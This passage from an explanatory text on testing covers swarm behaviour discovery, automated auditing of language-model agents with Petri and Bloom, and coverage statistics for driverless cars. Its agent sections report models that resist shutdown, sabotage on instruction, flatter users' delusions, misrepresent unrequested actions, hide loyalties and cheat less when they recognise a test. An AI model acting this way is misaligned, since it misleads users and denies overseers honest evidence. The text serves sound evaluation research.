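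In 2018, Brown and other colleagues applied novelty search to such swarms. The five numbers in their descriptor were average speed, angular momentum, group rotation and two measures of how the robots were spread out. The search found five group patterns, including milling, in which the robots circle a common centre. Nobody had known that such simple robots could do this. Mattson and Brown added a second sensor and found two more patterns. In one, a ring of robots circles inside another ring. In the other, the robots follow one another around a closed path with an inward bend.

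In *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots*, Mattson, Clark and Brown (2023) mixed two kinds of robot, each with its own four wheel speeds. With 24 robots and a limited choice of speeds and proportions, there were 189 billion possible swarms. The researchers found 23 patterns, 18 of them new for robots this simple. In one, a line of robots chases the others like a snake. Most of the patterns combine two already known ones, but the researchers think a few would have surprised a swarm engineer.

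Searches found more distinct patterns of swarm behaviour when a person took part. At the end of each of 50 rounds of novelty search, the program showed the person the three most novel swarms. This produced 16.7 distinct patterns on average, compared with 12.0 when the person looked at 150 random swarms. The best fully automatic method found 8.7, but it reduced its results to 20 examples, so it had fewer chances to show a rare pattern. The researchers were the judges and also decided which patterns counted as distinct.

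These searches varied the robots' control settings, so they explored what a type of robot could do. To test a finished system, testers would keep its software fixed and vary its surroundings, as Fontaine and Nikolaidis did. The same novelty formula would apply, but the swarm results do not show how many unexpected behaviours such a test would find.

### What the descriptor leaves out

A search for novelty can only detect differences that its descriptor records. In the delivery-robot example, a robot might stand still for 80% of one run because a door is closed, and for 80% of another because it is waiting for an answer from a remote operator. Both runs have the same descriptor, so after finding one, the search has little to guide it towards the other.

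If a descriptor of the San Francisco power cut contained only the cars' average speed and the number of cars standing still, the backlog of requests to remote assistants would look like an ordinary traffic jam. Adding the number of unanswered requests would distinguish the two, but testers would include it only if they already suspected that it mattered.

Quality-diversity search can find some failures that its descriptor does not capture. The descriptor used by Fontaine and Nikolaidis did not record whether the bottles were in line, but the search still found that failure because it kept the slowest run in each cell, whatever the cause. However, it keeps only one run per cell, so it would discard a second kind of failure in the same cell if that run was slightly faster. The researchers suggest starting with a simple descriptor, examining the failures, and then adding measures for what those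 failures reveal, such as how closely the bottles line up.

A descriptor can also record too much. Mattson, Clark and Brown compared novelty search with random sampling, using 5,000 simulated swarms for each. They grouped the results by descriptor, took 20 examples and counted the distinct patterns. One descriptor was the set of five hand-made numbers, and another came from a neural network trained on swarms of identical robots. The third came from ResNet18, a network trained to recognise everyday images. These are the averages over the six versions of each comparison:

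| Descriptor | Patterns from novelty search | Patterns from random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made numbers | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Network trained on swarms | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| ResNet18 | 4.8 | 7.7 |

ResNet18 was good at sorting random swarms but bad at guiding a search. Its descriptor has 512 numbers, many of which can change without making a difference meaningful to a person. Novelty search favoured those changes, and 61% to 72% of the examples it found had no interesting pattern, compared with 27% for random sampling. Before relying on a descriptor, testers should check that a search using it finds more patterns of interest than the same number of random runs.

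### Learning a descriptor from runs

Researchers can train a neural network to produce the descriptor instead of choosing its numbers themselves. Mattson and Brown started with images of the robots' paths from 10,000 random simulations. They made a cropped and rotated copy of each image, then trained the network to give the copy a descriptor closer to the original's than to another run's.

Next, a person sorted a small number of images into types of behaviour, adding new types as needed. The program turned these labels into comparisons, in each of which an image should be closer to another of its own type than to one of a different type. This makes good use of the person's time, because labelling just ten images of each of two types gives 10 × 9 × 10 × 2 = 1,800 comparisons.

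Mattson and Brown measured how often each descriptor placed two runs of the same type closer together than two runs of different types. For robots with two sensors, the hand-made descriptor was right 67.5% of the time. Training without labels raised this to 72.1%, and adding the labels and a filter for dull control settings raised it to 74.3%. The search then found 6.1 types of behaviour on average, compared with 5.1 using the hand-made descriptor alone and 5.3 using it with the filter. These counts include "random", the label for runs without a clear pattern.

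The search with the learned descriptor still missed the closed path with an inward bend. Random sampling found it once in 160 attempts, and the search with the hand-made descriptor sometimes found it too. The network learns from random runs, which may contain few or no examples of a rare behaviour, so it may never learn to distinguish that behaviour from others.

More recent work removes the human labels. In *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 6,000 simulated videos of eight robots. In three searches, the network found on average two examples of dispersal, where the robots spread out, while the hand-made descriptor found none. Since the 2018 search had already found dispersal, this is better evidence that the network can distinguish between behaviours than that it can discover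 new ones. The researchers also tested 30 of the control settings from both methods on real robots. Twenty produced the expected pattern on the first attempt and 27 within three.

Learned descriptors also depend on training choices. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues flipped some of their videos horizontally, which teaches the network to treat a left turn and a right turn as the same behaviour. This makes sense for a swarm in an empty arena, but it could hide a fault that a car shows only when turning left.

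The network also cannot learn from information missing from its input. Mattson and Brown point out that images of robots' paths do not capture behaviour that depends on wireless communication.

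## Generating test situations for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by writing text and calling tools, such as a web browser or a company's email system. To simulate its surroundings, testers need believable text, including the operator's instructions, the users' messages and the results that each tool returns. A second language model can write this text during the run. The trace of the run is a transcript, which a third model usually scores.

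### The auditor, the target and the judge

The *target* is the system under test. The *auditor* sets up the situation and plays everyone and everything the target deals with. The *judge* is the oracle, which reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a customer-service agent hides its mistakes. The auditor writes the shop's instructions to the agent, defines a tool for looking up orders and sends a customer's complaint. When the agent calls the tool, the auditor invents a record showing that the agent refunded the wrong person the day before. The auditor then plays a manager who asks what happened. The judge reads the exchange and scores the agent's honesty.

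The auditor responds to whatever the target does, so these simulations avoid the main weakness of replayed traffic, but testers lose some control over the scenario. They describe the situation in words, much like a functional scenario, and the auditor fills in the details during the run, so it may generate a different order record the next time. Testers can save the auditor's messages and resend them, but the messages may no longer fit once the target answers differently.

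The auditor's situations also have no natural probabilities. Testers of a driverless car can estimate how often pedestrians step into the road, but it is hard to estimate how often a real agent will discover that it refunded the wrong person. The share of runs that end in failure therefore depends heavily on which situations the auditor writes.

### Petri

In late 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released two open-source tools that generate test situations. Petri explores many kinds of behaviour, including some its users may not have expected, while Bloom measures one specified behaviour in depth.

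A Petri run starts from a *seed instruction*, a short description of what the auditor should test. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) used five seeds about cheating on programming tasks. For each seed, the auditor had to set up a debugging task with a test that was impossible to pass, and tell the target not to modify the tests.

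The auditor then writes the target's instructions, creates its tools and sends the first message. After each response, it chooses what to send next. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, or write the beginning of the target's reply and let the target continue. This resembles adaptive stress testing, except that the auditor gets no reward for keeping events likely.

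Finally, the judge scores the transcript on dimensions such as deception of the user or cooperation with misuse. Kissane and colleagues scored only the last branch of each run, which usually contains the auditor's most determined attempt, so the resulting failure rate is probably higher than the rate on first attempts.

The first release had 111 seeds, which Anthropic tried on 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released in January, raised the number to 181. Two different auditors ran every seed on each target, and three judges scored each transcript:

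181 × 2 = 362 transcripts, and 362 × 3 = 1,086 scores per target.

The 1,086 judgements are not independent, because three judges read each transcript. If only five seeds can provoke a behaviour, the evidence about it comes from just ten transcripts. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores depend on a largely arbitrary mix of seeds, so they are mainly useful for comparing models.

Reading the transcripts revealed a pattern in which xAI's Grok 4 took an action nobody had asked for and then misrepresented it when questioned. Separate high scores for unrequested actions and deception would not show that the two occurred together. Petri's users can discover such combinations, but they may miss a behaviour that none of the judge's dimensions describes unless they read the transcripts.

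### Bloom

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a tool for the next step, when testers already know which behaviour they want to measure. Testers write a description of the behaviour, add example transcripts if they have any, and choose settings such as the number of situations and the length of each run. Bloom then works in four stages:

1. In the *understanding* stage, a model reads the description and examples and writes a fuller account of the behaviour, including how it might arise and why it matters.
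2. In the *ideation* stage, a model writes the situations. Each specifies the setting, the simulated user, the target's instructions and tools, and how the behaviour might appear.
3. In the *rollout* stage, a model plays the user and the tools while the target responds. The run ends when the target shows the behaviour or reaches the maximum number of turns.
4. In the *judgment* stage, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. A second judge then reads the scores and summaries and reports on the whole set.

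Bloom's main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of runs that score at least 7. Bloom writes new situations each time, even from the same settings, so Gupta and colleagues recommend always reporting the settings with the result. For closer comparisons, testers can give every target the same single question.

Testers should also check that Bloom can find a behaviour they know is present. Gupta and colleagues instructed a model to behave in one of ten odd ways, such as defending the moral worth of objects, and compared it with the same model without the instructions. They hid the instructions from the rollout model and the judge. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours. For the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one.

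This check is fairly easy because a model following an explicit instruction tends to show the behaviour often. For defending objects, Anthropic reports a rate of about 70% with the instructions and nearly zero without them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides harder cases, with 56 models built to have hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalties, that they do not admit to when asked. Testers can use these models to find out which auditing methods uncover concealed behaviours.

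### Four behaviours in 16 models

Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models available in late 2025 for four behaviours. *Delusional sycophancy* means encouraging a user's delusions, such as a belief in telepathy with a pet. *Self-preservation* means resisting shutdown or replacement, and *self-preferential bias* means favouring oneself when asked to judge neutrally. In the *sabotage* test, the model had instructions to pursue a harmful secret goal alongside its main task. One such goal was to raise the prices of certain flights while running an airline's booking system.

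The researchers ran 100 situations three times for each behaviour and model, 19,200 runs in all. The ranges for OpenAI's GPT models cover most of the GPT models tested.

| Behaviour | Form of each run | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional sycophancy | Five-turn conversation | 0% | 9–52% |
| Sabotage on instruction | 15 turns with tools and no user | 0% | 12–49% |
| Self-preservation | Five turns with tools and no user | 10% | 15–67% |
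| Self-preferential bias | One question | 43% | 53–61% |

A model's score on one behaviour was a poor predictor of its score on another. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking encouraged delusions in only 2% of runs but scored between 42% and 74% on the other three behaviours. Results also changed considerably between versions of a model. Claude Opus 4.1 showed self-preservation in 85% of runs, and Opus 4.5 in 10%.

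The sabotage figure measures whether the target would follow a harmful instruction and could do so over a long run, not how often a model would sabotage its user's work unprompted. Settings also affect the results. In the sycophancy test, Gupta and colleagues did not let the targets reason before answering, although reasoning noticeably changed the results in other experiments.

Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the situations, played the users and tools, and judged the transcripts. This may have biased the results, in which the Claude models scored lowest overall. A simple preference for Claude is unlikely, because Opus 4.1 itself scored 85% for self-preservation, but subtler biases are possible. For example, an auditor may be better at provoking some companies' models than others.

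### Errors made by the judge

To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two judges rank the transcripts in the same order and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

| Judge | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 |
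| GPT-5 | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 |

The choice of judge clearly matters, but the table probably overstates Claude's advantage because the researchers had improved the judge's instructions by studying errors made by the top two models. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the best result is roughly 0.7 to 0.93.

A high correlation does not guarantee an accurate elicitation rate. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high would still rank them correctly, but it would count every 5 as a 7, and so as a case of the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared low, medium and high scores. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently at the two ends of the scale.

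Even a good judge can badly overestimate the rate of a rare behaviour. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 10 of 10,000 runs, and the judge recognises nine of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. It will flag about 109 transcripts, of which only nine are real cases. The measured rate is 1.09%, almost 11 times the true rate of 0.1%. Any forecast of even rarer responses based on the measured rate will also be wrong.

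A small set of hand-scored transcripts cannot rule out a high false-alarm rate. If a judge correctly passes 40 harmless transcripts, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. When flags are rare, it is better for people to read every flagged transcript, plus a random sample of the rest to look for missed cases.

Testers can check a judge's consistency by having it score the same transcript several times, though consistent scores may still be wrong. Gupta and colleagues had judges score each of 50 transcripts five times. The Claude judges almost always repeated their scores, while GPT-5's scores varied much more.

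### Situations that resemble one another

A language model asked for 100 situations may repeat the same few with different names. The model that designed robot layouts in the experiment by Hodge and colleagues was similarly repetitive, usually choosing the maximum number of obstacles and tiles. In Bloom's test of self-preferential bias, Claude Opus 4.1 tended to use one format when it had no examples and switched to another when it was given some.

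Bloom has a diversity setting to control this. At 0.2, a set of 50 situations contains ten separate ideas, each in five versions. If the results of versions of the same idea have a correlation of ρ, the set gives about as much information as

50 / (1 + 4ρ) independent situations.

With a correlation of 0.5, 50 runs give about as much information as 17 independent runs. Raising the setting to its maximum helps only if the 50 ideas really differ. The second judge's ratings of diversity rose with the setting, which is some evidence that they do. But that judge is also a language model and could overlook what all the situations have in common.

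The model that writes the situations also affects their content. When Gupta and colleagues asked for political questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. The model that plays the user affects the results too. One of the altered targets was instructed to become more and more cheerful during a conversation. Its average score was about 6 points higher than the ordinary model's when other models played the user, but only about 1 point higher when GPT-5 did. A team that used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the behaviour was almost absent.

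Bloom's settings can change how it ranks models, although Anthropic states that the ranking stays largely the same. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models for self-preferential bias under different settings and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if there is no agreement. *W* was 0.66 when they changed the number of examples but only 0.38 when they changed how much the evaluating model reasoned. Random rankings would score 0.38 or higher about one time in five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased under almost every setting, but the order of the other three was unreliable.

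They also repeated each of 50 situations five times. Situations with very high or very low average scores gave stable results, while those in the middle varied. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since five scores can average 9.5 out of 10 only if nearly all of them are 9 or 10. The unstable situations are still worth examining closely, for the same reason as the performance boundaries in Mullins's underwater tests.

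### When the target recognises the test

A target that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tests of models before their release. In one, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

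A model can suspect that a situation is a test without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos 5.2 for signs that it treated a situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts met that standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. The test understates the risk if the model became more careful in those transcripts, and overstates it if the model became less careful because nothing seemed to be at stake.

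The most direct way to measure how recognising a test affects an agent's behaviour is to run the same situation with and without a statement that it is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one situation with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and peralice chose this line because it had produced the most telling change in earlier tests. The drop may therefore differ in size elsewhere, but the result shows that recognising a test can make a large difference.

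Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The models had to respond properly to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in the tests.

Hsu and Arnesen attribute much of this gap to what the models believed the tests were measuring. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was wrong. For example, an agent that believes a test measures persistence might ignore a warning that it would obey in real work. Such beliefs may also help explain peralice's result, because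 the added line identified agents' behaviour as what was being measured.

Testers cannot assume that a model that recognises a test would always behave worse in a real situation, and they should not discard every run in which the model mentions a test. In Bloom's runs, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 often recognised the test and mostly scored low, but Grok 4 also recognised it repeatedly and still scored between 43% and 70%. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed an incident from their own tests and recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

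### Making situations more realistic

Some signs of a test come from careless simulation, such as a tool that returns inconsistent results or an obviously planted secret. Others come from the situation itself, such as the agent suddenly gaining unusual authority or learning of a plan to shut it down, which is suspicious even when the auditor writes the scenario well.

Petri 2.0 addressed the first kind in two ways. A separate model checked each of the auditor's messages and asked for a rewrite if it seemed unrealistic. Researchers also rewrote the seeds, adding specific and varied names and places, and making opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious. The median reductions in how often Claude models said they were in a test were:

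| Change | Relative reduction |
|---|---|
| Rewritten seeds | 21.7% |
| Realism check | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

If a model had mentioned the test in 40% of transcripts, the changes together would reduce this to about 21%. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic had no firm evidence of how much the changes reduced that.

As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer unrequested actions. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that missed opportunities were a likelier explanation than better behaviour. The opportunities now came later in the run, among routine material, and some targets never noticed them. Before counting such a run as a pass, testers should check that the target noticed the opportunity.

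To measure realism without relying on the target's statements, Kissane and colleagues showed a judge pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked which was the test. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge chose wrongly. It would be 50% if the two kinds of transcript were impossible to tell apart.

In ordinary Petri runs about cheating on programming tasks, the judge failed to identify the test 4.6% of the time. Kissane and colleagues then gave the auditor a library of instructions, tool definitions and program code from real use to copy or adapt. This raised the rate to 32.8%, so the judge still identified the test about two times in three.

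Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic runs. This is weak evidence that realism makes no difference, because each version had only 50 runs. If the model cheated in about half of them, a change of less than about 20 percentage points could easily go undetected. A model might also behave differently only when it is almost certain that a situation is real.

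Realistic materials helped much less when the situation was alarming. In a test where the target learned that it would be shut down, the win rate stayed near zero with the library alone. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library then raised it only to 19.3%. The same judge was more suspicious of real conversations when they contained harmful requests. Even a perfectly simulated emergency may therefore look like a test, because a real emergency may look like one too.

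### The versions now in use

Anthropic has since handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI, so that its results do not depend on any AI developer. Version 3.0, released in 2026, separates the auditor from the target so that testers can change one without changing the other. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current tool as a collaboration with AISI's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. AISI has made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

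Petri now includes Bloom. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, Bloom's understanding and ideation stages produce seed instructions and a scoring guide, which testers can edit. Petri's auditor then runs the conversations, and its judge scores them. The auditor can go back in a conversation and try another approach, which the original Bloom did not do, so rates from the new version may not be comparable with the 2025 results.

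An addition called Dish makes tests more realistic by running the target inside the software that surrounds it in real use. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, it works with three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The target runs in an isolated environment with the agent's real instructions and tools, so the auditor no longer has to invent them. In its developers' tests, Dish and a step that repeatedly criticised and rewrote the auditor's messages together tripled the realism win rate.

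An ordinary Petri run examines a model with instructions and tools made up for the test. With Dish, the test also covers the software that supplies the model's context and carries out its commands, so testers can find behaviour that arises from the model and software together.

### Groups of agents

Most of these tests have a single target. Petri 2.0 added seeds about collusion between agents, but if the auditor plays the other agents, their behaviour is the auditor's prediction of what such agents would do. To find out what a group of real agents would do, testers need to connect several copies of the target, just as testers of self-driving cars need several copies of the driving software to find a deadlock at a four-way stop.

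*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested groups of language-model agents with a simple naming game. In the basic version, 24 agents chose from ten names. The program repeatedly paired two agents at random and asked each to pick a name. They gained points if they picked the same one and lost points if they did not, and each then saw the other's choice. Each agent remembered only its last few games and did not know that it belonged to a larger group.

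At first, two agents choosing evenly among ten names would agree only one time in ten. As the games continued, the whole group settled on a single name, although no agent could see the group and nobody had told the agents to form a convention. This happened with all four language models in the study, and it also occurred in groups of up to 200 agents.

Some groups also had a preference that their members lacked. An agent tested alone might choose two names equally often, yet groups of such agents settled on one name much more often than the other. Testing only one agent's first choice would have missed this bias.

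A small difference in how agents respond to disagreement is enough to produce this effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every agent first picks A or B with equal probability and plays one game per round. Agents that agree keep their choice. After a disagreement, an agent that picked A switches 10% of the time, and one that picked B switches 30% of the time. If a share *x* of the agents currently picks A, the expected share in the next round is

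*x* + 0.2*x*(1 − *x*).

The share of agents picking A rises from 50% to 55% after one round, 89% after ten and more than 99% after 22. A single-agent test could detect the cause only if it included a disagreement and compared the responses to both names. Even then, a 20-percentage-point difference in how often agents switch would not obviously suggest that nearly the whole group would end up picking A.

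In another experiment, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always picked a name other than the one the group had settled on. A small minority of these agents could sometimes overturn the group's convention. A tester who checked only groups without such agents would miss this, so their number is worth varying.

The naming game is much simpler than the work companies give to agents, and its agents had no tools. It is good evidence that group behaviour can differ from individual behaviour, but it does not show how often this causes harm in practice. It also shows why a judge that reads one transcript at a time is not enough for groups. Each transcript shows only an agent trying to match its partner, and the convention becomes visible only when somebody counts the choices across all transcripts.

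## Measuring how much of the scenario space has been tested

After thousands of runs, testers want to know how much of the scenario space they have left untested. They often answer with a percentage called coverage, but the term has several meanings, and none of them is the probability that the system will fail.

### What testers count

Most coverage measures divide the number of different items that appeared in the runs by the number of items on a list. They differ in what the list contains:

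| Coverage of | Formula |
|---|---|
| Factor values | values tried / values listed |
| Combinations | pairs of values tried / pairs possible |
| Scenario types | types tested / types known from the world |
| Behaviour | behaviours observed / behaviours listed |
| Code | lines executed / lines in the program |

de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, sort published measures by two practical questions: whether the measure is a percentage, and whether testers could realistically reach 100%. The number of failures found is not a percentage, because nobody knows the total. Another measure estimates the whole space by fitting a growth curve to the part covered so far, and it reaches 100% only with infinite data.

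Tests can cover every value of each factor but few of the combinations. If two factors have five levels each, five runs can include every level of both factors (100% value coverage) but only five of the 25 pairs (20% pair coverage). One measure in the review breaks the operating domain into logical scenarios but checks each continuous factor separately, so it can miss untested combinations of those factors. This is a serious weakness in a search for emergent behaviour.

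Code coverage is even less informative about emergence. A test with one car, one dark traffic light and one remote assistant could execute every line of the code for requesting help without a queue forming. For neural networks, some testers measure the share of neurons that the tests activate, which has the same limitation. A more demanding measure counts a setting of the driving program as covered only if changing it changes a test's result.

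Testers can measure coverage of behaviour as the share of cells filled in a behaviour map, but some cells may be impossible to fill.

*Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) simulated one to five pedestrians beside a road with a driverless car, and counted the different situations that arose and the different actions the pedestrians took. It compared six programs for controlling the pedestrians, from random movement to programs that learned or planned when to cross. It treated a test as useful if a pedestrian entered the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision.

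Pedestrians that moved at random had by far the highest action coverage. But with one pedestrian, only 3.8% of their tests were useful, compared with 16.0% for the program that learned. Part of the difference in coverage arose because each test ended as soon as it became useful, which left the better programs less time to try other actions. The study also ignored how the car responded, so coverage could be high even if the car did the same thing in every test.

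### Requested, realised and valid coverage

When a learned world model generates the scenarios, testers do not always get what they ask for. They might request a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and get a daytime scene with only cars. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, therefore calculate three ratios:

- requested conditions that occurred / requested conditions
- conditions with valid evidence / conditions that occurred
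- requested conditions with valid evidence / requested conditions

A run provides valid evidence if it is plausible, does not duplicate another run, and its result was not caused by a simulator fault. Suppose testers request 40 conditions and 30 occur, but six of those occur only in runs affected by simulator faults. Then 75% of the requested conditions occurred, 80% of the conditions that occurred have valid evidence, and 60% of the requested conditions have valid evidence.

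An overall coverage score then combines single values and pairs:

α × (weighted average coverage of single factors) + (1 − α) × (pair coverage),

where α sets the balance between them.

To show why validity matters, Cui and colleagues collected 1,219 dangerous-looking events from a traffic simulator. Of these, 690 were faults of the simulation, such as an emergency stop where the map had a gap. They then chose 100 events in several ways:

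| Basis for choosing | Coverage | Valid failures | Simulator faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 23.6% | 15 | 55 |
| Coverage alone | 24.3% | 17 | 58 |
| Risk alone | 9.2% | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov | 22.9% | 99 | 0 |

Choosing for coverage admitted about as many simulator faults as choosing at random. WM-Cov admitted none, but its scoring formula subtracts points for events already labelled as faults, so this result depends on those labels. The researchers checked 141 events and confirmed the labels for simulator faults, but only 41% of all labels matched exactly, mainly because of disagreements about duplicates.

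Cui and colleagues also made 360 requests to an actual world-model simulator, and 304 produced complete runs. With one of the two driving programs, 84 of 90 requests for five-second runs were completed, but only 58 of 90 requests for 7.5-second runs were. In one group of requests, the driving program never responded at all. Testers who measured coverage by counting requests would have included those runs.

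### What clean runs prove

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance that 10,000 random runs miss it is 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

Testers who have seen no case of the behaviour can use the same formula to limit its rate. They look for the value of *p* at which *n* clean runs would have only a 5% chance:

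(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the behaviour does not occur in 10,000 runs, its rate is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without the behaviour. At 99% confidence, the limit after *n* such runs is 4.6/*n*. If the behaviour occurs once in *n* runs, the 95% limit is 4.7/*n*.

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the automatic check (the oracle) detects every occurrence of the behaviour. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

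Measuring coverage also depends on counting independent runs correctly. A simulated evening with 800 cars counts as one run, not 800, in a search for a fleet-wide backlog, because all the cars share the same power cut and assistants.

Finally, the bound applies to one behaviour at a time, and that behaviour must be defined without looking at the results. Suppose a system has 10,000 odd behaviours, each with a probability of one in a million per run. After 10,000 runs, testers will have seen about 100 of them. Each of the others is far rarer than the bound of 3 in 10,000, but together they will appear in about 1% of future runs.

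### Why the bound fails for chosen scenarios

The 3/*n* limit is a limit on the failure rate in the mix of scenarios from which the runs came. To apply it to service, testers must draw scenarios as often as they occur there. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, express the failure rate in service as

the sum, over all scenario types, of (share of real scenarios) × (failure rate within the type).

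Suppose testers run each of 30 scenario types 100 times and see no failures. Treating these as 3,000 random runs would give an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. But if one type makes up half of real driving, its 100 runs only show that it fails less than about 3% of the time. Failures in that type alone could therefore make the overall rate as high as 1.5%, 15 times the first figure.

Random runs are not always better at finding faults. For example, a fault might cause a failure in 1 in 10,000 real scenarios, with all the failures in one scenario type. Testers with 10,000 runs and 100 scenario types can run each type 100 times or draw scenarios at random from real driving.

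| Type's share of real driving | Failure rate within the type | Chance that equal shares miss it | Chance that random runs miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 0.003% | 37% |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% |

Equal shares work much better when the fault is concentrated in a rare type, and worse when it is spread thinly through a common one. Zhao and colleagues derive the general result and conclude that neither approach is always better.

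A steered search also breaks the assumption of independence, because each run depends on earlier ones. It may run a million scenarios near one boundary and none in a region where the system fails. Importance sampling can correct for this bias if testers know how likely the search was to choose each scenario, but most searches are not designed for this. A simple precaution is to estimate the failure rate from a separate set of random runs and use the steered runs only to find faults.

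### Scenario types nobody has met

A catalogue of scenario types may itself be incomplete. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, check this with the *coupon collector's problem*, which concerns how many random picture cards a collector must buy to complete a set. Their test has four steps:

1. Sort recorded traffic into types, such as lane changes and cut-ins, and calculate the frequency of each.
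2. Add a hypothetical type that nobody has seen, with a chosen probability, and scale down the others to make room for it.
3. Simulate random draws until every type has appeared, and repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws, *S*, that was enough in 95% of the simulations.

If the testers have more than *S* recordings and have seen no new type, they treat the catalogue as complete for types at least as common as the hypothetical one. The chance that *S* draws include every type is roughly the product, over all types, of

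1 − e^(−*pS*),

where *p* is the type's probability.

Hauer and colleagues tried four catalogues, three of them invented. For a hypothetical type with a probability of 0.001, three of the catalogues required about 3,000 recordings, which is the value of *n* at which the 3/*n* bound equals 0.001. The fourth required about 46,000 because it contained 15 types with probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005, and the simulated collector had to find all of those too.

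The larger number is more than testers need to rule out a single unseen type with a probability of 0.001. They do not need to find the rare types on their list again, so 3,000 recordings are enough. The extra recordings give some protection if several types are missing or if the missing ones are rarer. For example, testers would need about 5,300 recordings to be 95% confident of finding all of ten unseen types that each have a probability of 0.001.

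The result also depends on how finely testers divide the traffic. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, used a neural network to sort drone recordings of German motorways into different numbers of types. For a hypothetical type with a probability of 0.001, the requirement was:

| Types in the catalogue | Recordings required |
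|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

The training set contained 9,841 recordings, which would be enough to pass the test with 64 types but not with 128. A single type that appeared only once in those recordings would raise the requirement to about 29,500, which probably explains the jump.

Roßberg and colleagues write that their results contradict the earlier finding that the number of types makes no difference. The two studies are easier to reconcile than this suggests, because the rarest types largely determine the requirement and a finer division creates rarer types. The numbers do not apply directly to motorways, because the researchers balanced their data to contain about as many lane changes in each direction as cases of staying in lane.

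Both studies assume that the recordings are independent and come from the places where the system will operate. Hauer and colleagues point out that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios that occur in mountains.

### Estimating the unseen from types seen once

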